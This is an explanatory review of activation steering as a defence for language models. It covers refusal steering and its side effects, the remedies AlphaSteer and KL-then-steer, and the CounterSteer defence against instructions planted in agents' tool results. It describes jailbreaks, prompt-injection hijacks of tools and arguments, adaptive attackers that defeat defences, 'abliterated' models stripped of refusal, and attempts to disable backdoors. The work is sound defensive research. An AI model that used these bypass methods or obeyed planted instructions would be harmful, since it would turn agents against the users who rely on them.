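Removing refusals consistently made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to prolong conversations unnecessarily. Other effects depended on the model. Llama became much more willing to agree with toxic statements about demographic groups and did much worse on simple moral dilemmas, while Qwen hardly changed on either test. Across the benchmark, scores fell by up to 76 percentage points for social behaviours and 26 for moral judgement.

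Steering models to rely more faithfully on a supplied text, which was meant to reduce hallucination, also shifted Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. The researchers asked each model to agree with either a left-leaning or a right-leaning statement and recorded how often it chose the left-leaning one. The largest shifts in the benchmark were 28 percentage points to the left and 25 to the right. Steered models often gave invalid answers, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the two options instead. The shifts may therefore be weak evidence of what the models would write in a normal conversation about politics.

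Methods aimed at the same behaviour also had different side effects. Two methods made Llama less likely to invent facts, but one reduced its tendency to contradict a supplied text while the other increased it. Side effects measured with one method therefore do not reliably predict those of another.

Siu and colleagues suggest that models may store many concepts in overlapping directions, so that steering one concept also changes others. They present this as a hypothesis because they measured only the models' behaviour and did not trace any side effect to a particular overlap.

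Limiting the steering reduced entanglement in many cases. By default, the researchers rejected any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on harmless instructions. Without this filter, steering became more effective for refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. When they replaced the filter with conditional steering, entanglement usually fell again, with little loss of effectiveness.

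Conditional steering did not always help. Steering Llama to rely more faithfully on a supplied text still made it more biased and worse at moral questions, and it answered some harmful requests that it had previously refused. Steering Qwen against bias made it much worse at noticing contradictions in a text, and reducing one kind of bias could increase another. Part of the problem was that questions about bias look much like ordinary instructions, so the test that decides when to steer often triggered steering on requests that had nothing to do with bias.

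## Can the side effects be reduced?

Researchers have reduced the side effects of steering by applying it to fewer requests, changing the steering direction, and training the model to tolerate steering. Each method relies on a different assumption about the requests users will send.

### Steering only some requests

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced CAST, the conditional method that missed many disguised requests in the AdaSteer tests. It uses a refusal vector v, as ordinary steering does, and a condition vector c that represents the kind of request to steer. The edit is

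h + f(s) × αv

where s is the similarity between the activation h and the condition vector. The switch f(s) is 1 if s passes a threshold and 0 if it does not.

To calculate s, the software finds the part of h that lies along c, then takes the cosine similarity between h and that part. If h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), the part along c is (3, 0) and s is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would switch on the refusal vector for the rest of the answer. The full method also squashes the numbers in the part along c to make the test more predictable. In some layers, harmful requests have lower similarity than other requests, so the software steers when s is below the threshold. For Hermes 2 Pro, a model with 8 billion weights, it checks layer 7 and uses a threshold of 0.048 in this way.

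Lee and colleagues made the condition vector from 4,050 machine-written harmful requests and as many everyday instructions. An automatic search then chose the layer, the threshold, and whether to steer above or below that threshold. They measured refusals on 450 new harmful requests and 500 new everyday instructions. The table shows refusal rates without steering and with conditional steering.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
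|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 46% → 91% | 0% → 2% |
| OLMo SFT 7B | 53% → 86% | 5% → 6% |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19% → 83% | 1% → 2% |

Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B refused 76% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones. Constant steering raised both refusal rates in all seven models tested.

*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared constant and conditional steering on seven kinds of jailbreak, the harmless questions in XSTest, and 100 arithmetic problems from GSM8K.

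| Model | Measure | No steering | Constant | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jailbreaks refused | 49% | 100% | 83% |
| | Harmless questions answered | 92% | 4% | 90% |
| | GSM8K | 81% | 65% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Jailbreaks refused | 21% | 100% | 67% |
| | Harmless questions answered | 97% | 72% | 94% |
| | GSM8K | 96% | 1% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Jailbreaks refused | 25% | 99% | 73% |
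| | Harmless questions answered | 82% | 6% | 76% |
| | GSM8K | 79% | 0% | 0% |

(The paper's printed averages for Llama don't match its results for the individual attacks, so the Llama figures here and below are averages of those results.)

Conditional steering preserved the answers to XSTest but severely reduced accuracy on arithmetic. Sheng and colleagues found that maths questions fell on the harmful side of Llama's threshold, so the model refused them. They were testing a competitor to their own method, and different examples or a different threshold might have avoided the problem. *PatchBench*, for instance, recorded almost no loss on MMLU when it applied CAST to the same model. Still, a threshold that separates harmful requests from everyday instructions can misclassify a harmless subject that neither set of examples covers.

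The opposite mistake leaves a harmful request with no protection from steering at all. If a share d of attacks triggers the edit, the overall success rate is

d × (rate with steering) + (1 − d) × (rate without steering)

Suppose steering cuts an attack's success rate from 60% to 5%, but is applied only to the 90% of attempts that the test catches. The attack's overall success rate is then 10.5%, and more than half of its successes come from the 10% of attempts that the test misses.

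The loss can be worse than this formula suggests if the classifier misses the requests for which steering matters most. Stickland and colleagues used a separate classifier, Llama Guard 2, to decide when to steer a specially trained version of Llama-2-chat-7B. It flagged 70% of the prompts in their jailbreak test. Steering every prompt cut the attack success rate from 20.4% to 17.7%, but steering only the flagged ones cut it to 19.2%, so more than half of the benefit was lost. These differences are small, and noise may account for some of them. The model's MT-Bench score was 6.43 with steering on every prompt and 6.63 with steering only on flagged prompts, the same as without steering.

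Lee and colleagues also reversed the condition, so that the model refuses everything except one recognised topic. This worked even on four kinds of request absent from the training examples, including gambling and malware. It worked less well when the permitted topic resembled the others, as legal advice did. The approach could suit a medical assistant but not a general chatbot, which has no single topic to permit.

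### Removing part of the vector

A vector for a harmless purpose may point partly away from refusal. Orthogonal projection removes that part:

v′ = v − (v·u)u

Here u is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The same formula removes a direction from an activation, but in this case the engineer applies it once, to the steering vector.

Suppose v = (1, −2) and u = (0.6, 0.8). The component of v along u is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so adding v would lower every request's safety margin by 1. Subtracting −1 × (0.6, 0.8) from v gives v′ = (1.6, −1.2), which has no component along u, so adding v′ leaves the margin unchanged.

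The correction is incomplete if refusal also depends on another direction. If that direction were (0, 1), the correction would shrink the vector's component along it only from −2 to −1.2. This may be why Li and colleagues found that removing the refusal component did not fully restore safety.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*, instead searched for the direction whose removal does the most good. (They also call their method CAST, but it has nothing to do with conditional steering.) They score each corrected vector with three losses:

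- **Safety loss:** how much less likely the model becomes to use refusal words such as "cannot" in the first four tokens of its reply to a harmful request, compared with the unsteered model.
- **Effect loss:** how far the model's output probabilities move from those under the original vector, on prompts about the trait the vector controls.
- **False-refusal loss:** how much more likely refusal words become on harmless questions that sound dangerous, again compared with the unsteered model.

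The search minimises the safety loss while keeping the effect loss below a small limit ε and the false-refusal loss at or below zero. It does this by lowering the sum

L(safety) + λ₁[L(effect) − ε] + λ₂L(false refusal)

After each step, the software raises the weight λ₁ or λ₂ if the result violates the matching limit, and lowers it if the result is well within that limit. An engineer sets the limits but doesn't have to guess the weights. The procedure may not find the best possible direction or meet both limits exactly.

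The tests covered vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction from humans), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows the attack success rate, averaged over these vectors and seven test conditions.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
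| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the known refusal direction helped little on two of the three models, but the learned direction brought all three close to or below their unsteered rates.

Li and Kasneci trained their correction on plain harmful requests and three fixed jailbreak templates, and it also worked against GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, which they added for the test. On Qwen2.5-14B, the original vectors raised AutoDAN's success rate by 37 percentage points, and the corrected ones by 2.5. The paper also reports that no attack's success rate was more than 5 points above its unsteered rate, but that figure is an average over the three vectors. With stronger steering on Llama, the corrected corrigibility vector still raised one template's success rate by 12.5 points, compared with 47 for the original.

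The corrected vectors kept 105% of the intended effect on Qwen2.5-7B, 113% on Llama and 88% on Qwen2.5-14B, according to a judging model. False refusals on everyday instructions hardly changed. On XSTest, they rose at most 3.2 points above the unsteered model's rate.

Both limits were necessary. On Llama with the corrigibility vector, dropping the limit on false refusals raised them by 13 points, and dropping the limit on how much of the intended effect could be lost made the model less corrigible than with no steering. Dropping both raised false refusals by 50 points. A careful search can therefore find a harmful direction worth removing from a vector, but many nearby choices would damage something else. Removing two directions from the power-seeking vector on Qwen2.5-7B made attacks slightly less successful than removing one, but it halved the intended effect.

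The correction also has to be learned again for each vector. When Li and Kasneci removed the average of their three learned directions from a sycophancy vector, they eliminated only about half of the added risk. The method repairs safety but does not restore ability. Llama's GSM8K score fell by 6 or 7 points with the original vectors and by about the same amount with the corrected ones.

*OPIUM* describes a related method that optimises a replacement vector without training the model. The method is meant to correct useful vectors that also weaken safety, and refusal vectors that make the model refuse harmless requests.

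### Leaving harmless requests alone

Sheng and colleagues' own method, AlphaSteer, replaces the fixed vector with a matrix Δ. The edit is

h + λΔh

where λ is the steering strength. The added vector Δh depends on the request. Ideally it is zero for harmless requests and equal to the refusal vector r for harmful ones.

AlphaSteer keeps the steering close to zero for harmless requests by using only directions in which their activations have almost no component. The directions with exactly no component form what is called the null space. Suppose harmless requests produce activations such as (3, 0) and (5, 0), while a harmful one produces (4, 2). The second number is always zero for harmless requests, so AlphaSteer uses only that number. If r = (−1, 3), Δ can multiply the second number by (−0.5, 1.5). This adds 2 × (−0.5, 1.5) = r to the harmful request's activation and nothing to the harmless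 ones.

A new kind of harmless request with the activation (3, 1) would get half the refusal vector. AlphaSteer doesn't separately test whether a request is harmful, but it still relies on future harmless requests resembling the ones used to build it.

Real activations are rarely exactly zero in any direction, so Sheng and colleagues treated the 60% of directions where activations from harmless prompts were smallest as the null space. They then used linear regression to map activations from harmful prompts onto r. They built the matrices from about 14,000 harmless and 2,000 harmful prompts, which included none of the seven kinds of jailbreak used in the test. The table shows results before and after steering.

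| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks refused | 49% → 93% | 21% → 97% | 25% → 98% |
| Harmless XSTest questions answered | 92% → 91% | 97% → 96% | 82% → 79% |
| GSM8K | 81% → 84% | 96% → 95% | 79% → 79% |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 45% → 46% | 67% → 65% | 44% → 43% |

This is a much better trade-off than either constant or conditional steering achieved in the same tests. The changes in maths scores are too small to mean much, since each is based on 100 questions.

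The large set of harmless prompts was essential. With 3,000 prompts instead of 14,000, Llama answered only 58% of the XSTest questions. But the set did not need to include every subject. When all the maths prompts were removed, Llama's GSM8K score stayed at 84% and Qwen's fell only from 95% to 91%, probably because other prompts covered most of the same directions.

The size of the null space also matters. Treating 99% of directions as null raised Llama's refusal rate on jailbreaks to 99% but cut its GSM8K score to 33%. A small increase in steering strength can also change refusals sharply. Against one version of FlipAttack, which disguises a request by scrambling its text, Llama refused 2% of attempts at a strength of 0.4 and 99% at 0.5. An engineer who tuned the strength on easier attacks could easily choose a value too low for this one.

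Sheng and colleagues also ran GCG with full access to the steered model, so it could adapt its attack strings to the defence. AlphaSteer blocked 95.5% of these attacks on Llama, while a constant refusal vector blocked 79.5%. These results are better evidence than results on a list of old prompts, but they cover only one attack method, run for 200 optimisation steps.

Building the matrices for Llama took 90 seconds. Fine-tuning Llama to refuse, on the same amount of data, took 20 minutes and blocked only 69% of the jailbreaks. At run time, each steered layer multiplies by a matrix of about 17 million numbers instead of adding a vector of 4,096. Each matrix is only about 0.2% of the model's size.

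A simpler design may work better. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) describes a gate that sets the steering strength for each token, and reports better trade-offs than AlphaSteer on three models, using MMLU to measure ability. Engineers can also see which tokens triggered the steering, which is harder with AlphaSteer's matrices.

### Training the model to tolerate steering

Stickland and colleagues took a different approach in 2024 with KL-then-steer. They first fine-tuned a model to give its usual answers to harmless prompts even while steered, then applied the steering vector they wanted.

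The training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here p comes from the steered model in training and q from the unsteered original. Suppose the original starts a harmless answer with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time. If steering makes the two equally likely, the divergence is 0.51. If training then brings the steered probabilities back to 88% and 12%, the divergence falls to about 0.002.

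The researchers trained the model on 200,000 ordinary chatbot conversations. In seven-eighths of the training steps, they added a randomly chosen steering vector, made by contrasting sentences about different subjects, such as crime and tennis. They left the vector out of the other steps so that the model would also work normally without steering.

Steering still works against jailbreaks after this training, even though the model learns to ignore the vector in the training conversations. Stickland and colleagues' explanation is that jailbreaks look unlike those conversations, so the model doesn't learn to ignore the vector when responding to them. If so, the method may protect least against jailbreaks that resemble ordinary conversations.

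The table shows attack success rates and MT-Bench scores for Llama-2-chat-7B.

| Model | Steering strength | Hand-written jailbreaks | Prefilling attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| KL-then-steer | 0 | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |

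The training recovered most of the lost quality at a strength of 0.5, but only about a quarter of it at 0.75. Safety improved modestly in every case. The paper's headline claim of preventing 44% of jailbreaks applies to the method combined with DPO, which fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In the paper's main results, that combination lowered the success rate of hand-written jailbreaks by a third, from 20.3% to 13.5%.

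DPO alone lowered it to 14.3%, with an MT-Bench score of 6.43. Training took 50 minutes with DPO and 12 hours with KL-then-steer. KL-then-steer's training also gives up one of steering's main advantages, that an engineer can apply it to an unmodified model. For a single known problem, ordinary fine-tuning was the better choice here.

KL-then-steer makes more sense if a developer expects to need new vectors later. The same trained model could also be steered with a vector against sycophancy, though the researchers had not trained it for that purpose. With the vector applied at the same strength to both models, the trained model chose the user's suggested answer 35% of the time, compared with 41% for the original, and the correct answer 41% of the time, compared with 37%.

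*LLM-VA* (2026) describes a faster way to prepare a model, without fine-tuning. It calculates a change to the weights that makes the model's tendency to answer depend on whether it classifies the request as safe. Across 12 models, this preserved about 96% of their usefulness, but the edit is permanent, so a developer cannot turn it on or off for individual requests.

### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | Extra data | Extra computation | Assumption about future requests | Tested on attacks not used to build it? |
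|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional steering | 4,050 harmful and 4,050 harmless prompts | A search for the threshold, then one test per request | Harmful requests trigger the test and harmless ones don't | Yes, but only in later work by other teams |
| Li and Kasneci's correction | 1,844 harmful, 1,000 harmless and 800 to 900 trait prompts | 90 to 120 minutes per vector, then none | New attacks exploit the same part of the vector | Yes: GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR |
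| AlphaSteer | About 14,000 harmless and 2,000 harmful prompts | 90 seconds on Llama-3.1-8B, then one matrix multiplication per steered layer | Harmless requests resemble those in the data | Yes: seven kinds of jailbreak |
| KL-then-steer | 200,000 conversations | 12 hours, then none beyond the steering itself | Harmless requests resemble the training data and attacks don't | Yes: hand-written jailbreaks and prefilling |

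The right method depends on which side effect a developer needs to fix. Li and Kasneci's correction addresses cases where a vector for concise answers makes jailbreaks easier. On Qwen2.5-7B, their original vector raised the average attack success rate by 8 points, while the corrected one lowered it by 12 and shortened answers just as much. If a refusal vector blocks too many harmless requests, AlphaSteer has stronger results than conditional steering, provided the developer can collect enough examples of ordinary users' requests. These AlphaSteer tests used models with at most 9 billion weights, and Sheng and colleagues did not test reasoning models.

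## Can attackers get round a steering defence?

The answer depends on what the attacker knows and controls. Three kinds of attacker need separate treatment:

- An attacker who can only send text sees the model's replies and can rewrite a prompt that fails. Xiong and colleagues tested this kind of attacker when they found that steering for unrelated purposes made jailbreaks easier.
- An informed attacker also works by sending text, but knows how the defence works. The best-informed have copies of the model and the steering vector to practise on.
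- An attacker who controls the running model can edit its activations or switch the steering off.

Papers differ in how much they assume an adaptive attacker knows about the defence. The attacker in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) knows the defence's inputs and decision rules but cannot access its weights. Other adaptive attackers know nothing about the defence and learn only from which attempts succeed.

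### Why old attacks are a weak test

Most tests of steering use a fixed list of attacks that people wrote against other systems. A defence can block the whole list by reacting to features that those attacks happen to share. An informed attacker can look for an attack that lacks those features.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how misleading such lists can be by testing 12 published defences against jailbreaks and planted instructions. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and used a lot of computation, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. In a competition they ran, over 500 human participants collectively beat the defences in every scenario, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a subset of those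 scenarios.

None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested steers activations at run time, so their results don't prove that steering would fail too. The closest to steering is Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its own harmful internal representations. The researchers broke it in 100% of their tests.

Few steering defences have been tested against attackers who adapt to them. AlphaSteer blocked most GCG attacks run against the steered model, but GCG is a general-purpose attack, and Nasr and colleagues criticise defence papers for using such attacks without adapting them to the defence. *Steering Beyond the Support*, which proposes a new steering defence, argues that existing ones rely too heavily on a limited training set and so fail on unfamiliar jailbreaks. In June 2026, Mitra's *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* found no systematic comparison of inference-time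 safety methods.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) put a steering defence through much harder tests. The defence, from Microsoft, protects agents against indirect prompt injection. An attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will later read, such as a web page or an email. The user asks for something innocent, the agent fetches the material with one of its tools, and the model treats the planted text as an order. This can do more harm than an attack in a chat, because an agent can pay bills and send messages.

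Russinovich counts either of two outcomes as a successful attack. In a tool hijack, the agent uses a tool that the attacker chose, for example to send an email that nobody asked for. In parameter manipulation, the agent uses the right tool but fills in an argument (an input value) that the attacker chose, such as a different recipient.

The defence assumes that a model represents text differently when it is about to obey it. Russinovich looks for that difference separately in each model:

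1. Build pairs of episodes that match except for whether the model follows the planted instruction. The set also varies how much authority the instruction claims and whether the user told the agent to obey the material.
2. Average the activations over the planted text on each side, and subtract one average from the other.
3. Check that different parts of the data give similar directions, and that the direction still separates the two sides at a level of claimed authority left out of the data.
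4. Test whether the direction affects behaviour. On new episodes, subtracting it must make the model follow planted instructions less often, and adding it must make the model follow them more often. The model must also keep doing its ordinary work, since an agent that did nothing would be perfectly safe.

The last step eliminated some convincing candidate directions. One separated attacks cleanly, but steering with it left the attack success rate at 30%. That direction probably reflected the model's decision without influencing it, a weakness probes can also have.

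Four of the five models passed both the addition and subtraction tests. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding the direction raised the success rate of planted instructions from 13.5% to 55.8%. Gemma-4-31B passed only the subtraction test. Without steering, it already followed every planted instruction it was tested on, so adding the direction could not raise the rate.

### A constant edit to tool results

Once the direction has passed, the software applies this edit:

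h′ = ‖h‖ × (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

Here d is the direction scaled to length 1, σ is the standard deviation of the recorded activations along it, and α is the steering strength. The formula subtracts ασd from the activation h, then rescales the result to h's original length. If h = (3, 4), d = (1, 0) and ασ = 3, the subtraction gives (0, 4), which has length 4. Rescaling it to the original length of 5 gives (0, 5).

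The edit applies at three layers to every token of text that a tool returns, while the model processes it. It doesn't apply to the system prompt, the user's messages or the model's own writing, so a conversation without tool results runs exactly as it would without the defence. On gpt-oss-20b, the edit added no measurable time or memory use.

Conditional steering with CAST fails when a disguised request doesn't trigger the edit. CounterSteer has no trigger for attackers to avoid, because it makes its edit without first checking whether the text is an attack. As a result, it also edits harmless tool results.

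Russinovich tested the defence on five open-weight models with 8 billion to about 106 billion weights. The table shows success rates for held-out attacks, which he had not used to build or tune the defence. A range covers several kinds of attack. AgentDojo is a set of simulated jobs, such as banking and booking travel, in which an agent uses tools and may come across planted instructions. The last column shows how many ordinary AgentDojo tasks the model completed with the defence, as a share of those it completed without it.

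| Model | Held-out attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo episodes compromised | Ordinary tasks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 59–98% → 0–13.5% | 47.5% → 7.9% | 94% |
| Qwen3-30B | 52–100% → 0–17% | 48.9% → 7.2% | 94% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87–96% → 0–4% | 23.9% → 0.6% | 93% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 81% → 2% | 22.2% → 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% → 4% | 10.0% → 5.0% | 100% |

These are large reductions with modest drawbacks. On gpt-oss-20b, all the remaining AgentDojo compromises came from tasks in which the user had told the agent to act on instructions in the material. The attacker never succeeded in the other 141 episodes, compared with 39% of the time without the defence. Russinovich argues that obeying the material may be correct when the user has asked for it, and that a separate system should control whose instructions count.

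Testing on held-out attacks also changed which version of the defence he used. During development, a rival version let 6% of parameter manipulation attacks on web pages succeed, compared with 13% for the existing version. On held-out attacks, the rival let 17% succeed, compared with 4% for the existing version. Lu and colleagues did not check their figures for activation capping in this way.

### What the constant edit costs

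The last column of the table makes the defence look slightly better than it is. The figure for gpt-oss-20b doesn't count unusual space and dash characters in the model's answers as errors. Counting them lowers it from 94% to 85%, which would matter if other software needed an exact match. Llama-3.1-8B completed at most 15 of 56 ordinary tasks even without the defence, so the defence had little performance to reduce. On AgentDyn, a harder set of tasks, GLM-4.5-Air kept only 79% of its performance.

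The edit can also make it harder for the model to reason about the text it covers. When Russinovich placed test questions inside tool results, gpt-oss-20b's score stayed at 91% on GSM8K but fell from 81% to 70% on MMLU and from 67% to 52% on IFEval, which tests instruction following. MMLU accuracy held up when the right answer was the first option but fell by 9 to 12 points when it was any of the others.

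In an early run on gpt-oss-20b, steering along CounterSteer's direction lowered performance on ordinary tasks by 15 percentage points, while pushing the activations equally far in each of two random directions lowered it by 22 and 27 points. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from the size of the edit. O'Brien and colleagues' experiments on Phi-3 Mini did not settle this question, and the answer for that model could be different.

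The choice of direction mattered much more for safety. On one set of held-out attacks, 2.6% succeeded with CounterSteer's direction, compared with 19% with a random direction of matching strength.

### When the attacker adapts

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, built an automated attacker that revises a planted instruction according to whether earlier versions worked. It can't see the model's weights and isn't told which defence is running. They tested it against PIGuard, a classifier that screens tool results for planted instructions. On a GPT-4o-mini agent, PIGuard blocked every attack from a fixed list, but the adaptive attacker succeeded 28% of the time.

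Russinovich ran the same attacker against CounterSteer. The attacker's success rate fell from 67% to 17.5% on gpt-oss-20b and from 73% to 18.8% on Qwen3-30B, but only from 38% to 31% on Llama-3.1-8B.

On gpt-oss-20b, most of the remaining successes didn't depend on adaptation, since the attacker's starting attempts already succeeded 14.7% of the time. Attacks succeeded most often on banking tasks, at 46%. The user had often asked the agent to pay whatever a document listed, so a false entry could work without looking like an instruction. Ma and colleagues likewise found that agents are most vulnerable when the user asks them to choose an action based on the material they read.

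The attacker had only six rounds to improve its attacks, and nobody has measured what a longer search would achieve. Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4.5-Air were not tested against adaptive attacks.

Russinovich also tested an attacker who had the model's weights, the exact steering vector and its strength, and who used gradients to search for text that would defeat the defence on gpt-oss-20b. The attack hijacked the agent's tools in 2 of 52 cases. Similar searches against Qwen3-30B, and against arguments instead of tools, were inconclusive. The gpt-oss-20b result suggests that CounterSteer depends very little on keeping the vector secret, but it is weaker evidence of how the defence would fare against a better search. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend other methods.

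Russinovich also tested the defence on human-written attacks from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people submitted more than 461,000 attacks on an email assistant. The test replayed the 2,018 different texts that had fully succeeded in the competition, using 2,052 episodes. On gpt-oss-20b, attacks succeeded in 128 episodes without the defence and in none with it. On Qwen3-30B, they succeeded in 117 of 1,537 episodes without the defence and in none with it.

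The replay used a fixed list of attacks that contestants had developed against other models and defences, and only 6% of them worked on gpt-oss-20b with no steering. CounterSteer has not yet been tested against people who can try an attack on it, see what happens and try again. This is probably the most important gap in the evidence, because human attackers did better than automated ones in Nasr and colleagues' tests.

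### Right tool, wrong value

CounterSteer's main weakness is parameter manipulation, in which the agent does the task it was given but with one wrong value. For example, a user might ask an agent to email a report to a colleague, and planted text gets the agent to send it to a different address.

Russinovich let an attacker try 24 wordings on each of 18 development samples. With CounterSteer running on gpt-oss-20b, at least one wording changed a tool call's argument in 13 samples, but only 3 samples had a tool hijacked. The defence lowered the success rate per attempt at changing an argument from 71% to 30%, but it protects much less against an attacker who can keep trying. On a stricter count, which requires the attacker's exact text to appear in the tool call, the attacker succeeded on 1 sample with the defence and 3 without.

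The likely reason is that the model selects the value after the edit has taken effect. Russinovich trained linear probes to predict from the activations whether an attack would succeed. A probe's AUC is 0.5 if it does no better than chance and 1 if it is always right. Probes on the planted text scored only 0.53, while those at the point where the model writes the altered value scored between 0.82 and 0.90.

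In between, the model usually quotes the planted text in its own reasoning and then adopts it. CounterSteer edits only the tool result, not that reasoning. A linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated way, so the probe result doesn't prove that the decision is absent earlier.

Russinovich also added a later edit, made while the model was writing, at the greatest strength that left its ordinary work intact. The search still succeeded on 11 of the 18 samples. On a separate set of 65 attacks, 4 succeeded with the extra edit and 5 without it, which is no clear difference.

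He suggests combining CounterSteer with a system that tracks where each value came from, but did not test this. One such system, ROPE, accepts a value for a protected argument only if it came from the user or a source the user named.

### Fine-tuning and filters in the same tests

Most of the defences compared with CounterSteer did worse on either security or ordinary tasks. The next table gives results for gpt-oss-20b. PromptGuard-2, PIGuard and the DeBERTa filter are classifiers that remove suspicious tool results. Spotlighting marks the tool text and instructs the model to treat it as data. AGRI checks the activations for signs of an attack and, if it finds any, inserts a warning into the model's reasoning. SecAlign fine-tunes the model to ignore planted instructions. CounterSteer's figures differ slightly from those above because they come from a separate run.

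| Defence | AgentDojo episodes compromised | Success of the adaptive attacker | Ordinary tasks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 67% | – |
| CounterSteer | 9% | 17.5% | 91% |
| SecAlign | – | 16% | 90% |
| AGRI | 6% | 14% | 78% |
| PromptGuard-2 | 20.5% | 53% | 100% |
| PIGuard | 1% | 17% | 58% |
| DeBERTa filter | 3% | 15% | 47% |
| Spotlighting | 42% | 58.5% | 92.5% |

Two of the filters stopped about as many adaptive attacks as CounterSteer, but they deleted so much harmless material that the agent lost around half its performance on ordinary tasks. PromptGuard-2 did not reduce that performance but gave little protection. AGRI was slightly more secure than CounterSteer on this model but reduced performance on ordinary tasks more. On Qwen3-30B, AGRI did not reduce performance, but adaptive attacks succeeded against it 41% of the time, compared with 19% against CounterSteer.

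SecAlign, which uses fine-tuning, was the strongest alternative to CounterSteer. It matched CounterSteer against the adaptive attacker and did far better on parameter manipulation, where the search succeeded on 1 of 18 samples against SecAlign and 13 against CounterSteer. An older comparison on AgentDojo, with a tighter limit on the model's output length, found 9 compromises in 180 episodes for SecAlign and 12 for CounterSteer, a difference too small to show which is better. SecAlign requires retraining the model, whereas CounterSteer leaves the weights unchanged but needs a new vector for each model. Finding and testing a vector for Llama-3.1-8B took a day.

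SecAlign's advantage may be smaller than it looks, because its training data included the kinds of wording used in the search. Nasr and colleagues also tested Meta SecAlign, a released model trained with a similar method. Attacks from a fixed AgentDojo list succeeded against it 2% of the time, but the success rate rose to 96% when they adapted the attack. They also got past PIGuard 71% of the time and three other filters more than 90% of the time. CounterSteer's lower figures come from tests against a weaker attacker, so they don't show that steering is more robust. For an operator who can afford to retrain the model and cares most about the values in tool calls, SecAlign still has better results than CounterSteer.

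### When the attacker runs the model

Even the best-informed attacker in the CounterSteer tests could only plant text. Knowing an open-weight model's weights does not give an outsider access to someone else's agent, its passwords or the software that steers it.

Anyone who controls an open-weight model can remove its steering or reverse it. In *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking*, Chen, Dong and Xie (2026) used steering to raise the average harmfulness score of models hardened against jailbreaks from 6% to 70%. *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (2026) reports that the problem extends to agents, based on four families of open-weight models.

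This kind of control is common. *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 post by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reports that more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names. The term means that someone has removed the model's refusal direction. People have downloaded some of these models millions of times.

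## Does steering fix behaviour or only mask it?

A developer who claims to have fixed a model's behaviour could mean any of three things:

- The behaviour stays away after the steering stops.
- The behaviour stays away in situations that nobody tested.
- Whatever caused the behaviour inside the model is gone.

Steering at inference leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it cannot prevent a behaviour from returning once the steering stops. This may matter little to a company that steers every request on its own servers, but it matters more when the weights are public.

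The evidence on whether steering works in new situations is mixed. AlphaSteer blocked kinds of jailbreak that were missing from its data, but Hao and colleagues' vectors had no obvious effect once the questions resembled real users' requests. The cause of the behaviour remains in the weights, though steering might still interrupt it each time the model runs. This is easiest to study with a deliberately planted behaviour.

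### Trying to switch off a backdoor

A backdoor is a harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, that someone trains a model to show only when its input contains a trigger, such as a certain word or date. In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models, each with up to 8 billion weights, by steering the models' activations.

Backdoors are a concern with the "abliterated" models on Hugging Face. Individuals upload most of these, and all of them have different weights from the original model, so a user would have no easy way to tell if an uploader had added a backdoor along with the abliteration. A steering vector that disabled any backdoor would let people run such a model without first finding out whether it had one.

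Harabor and colleagues found their first direction using a method from an Anthropic post, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (a "sleeper agent" is a model with a backdoor). The method records a model's activations as it answers a general question, such as whether it is doing something dangerous, with "yes" and with "no", and uses the difference between the two sets of activations as a probe. Harabor and colleagues used six such questions.

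Steering along this direction worked no better than steering in random directions. Within a family of models, no single steering intervention switched off the backdoor in every member without breaking the model. Failing to beat random directions is strong evidence that a vector doesn't have its labelled effect, though beating them is only weak evidence that it does. A probe can detect that a backdoor is active without identifying anything that causes the backdoor to work, much like the direction Russinovich rejected while developing CounterSteer.

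A direction built from the trigger worked better, which suggests that steering can interfere with a backdoor if the vector is close enough to the backdoor's mechanism. However, users would not normally know the trigger, and a user who did could delete it from every prompt.

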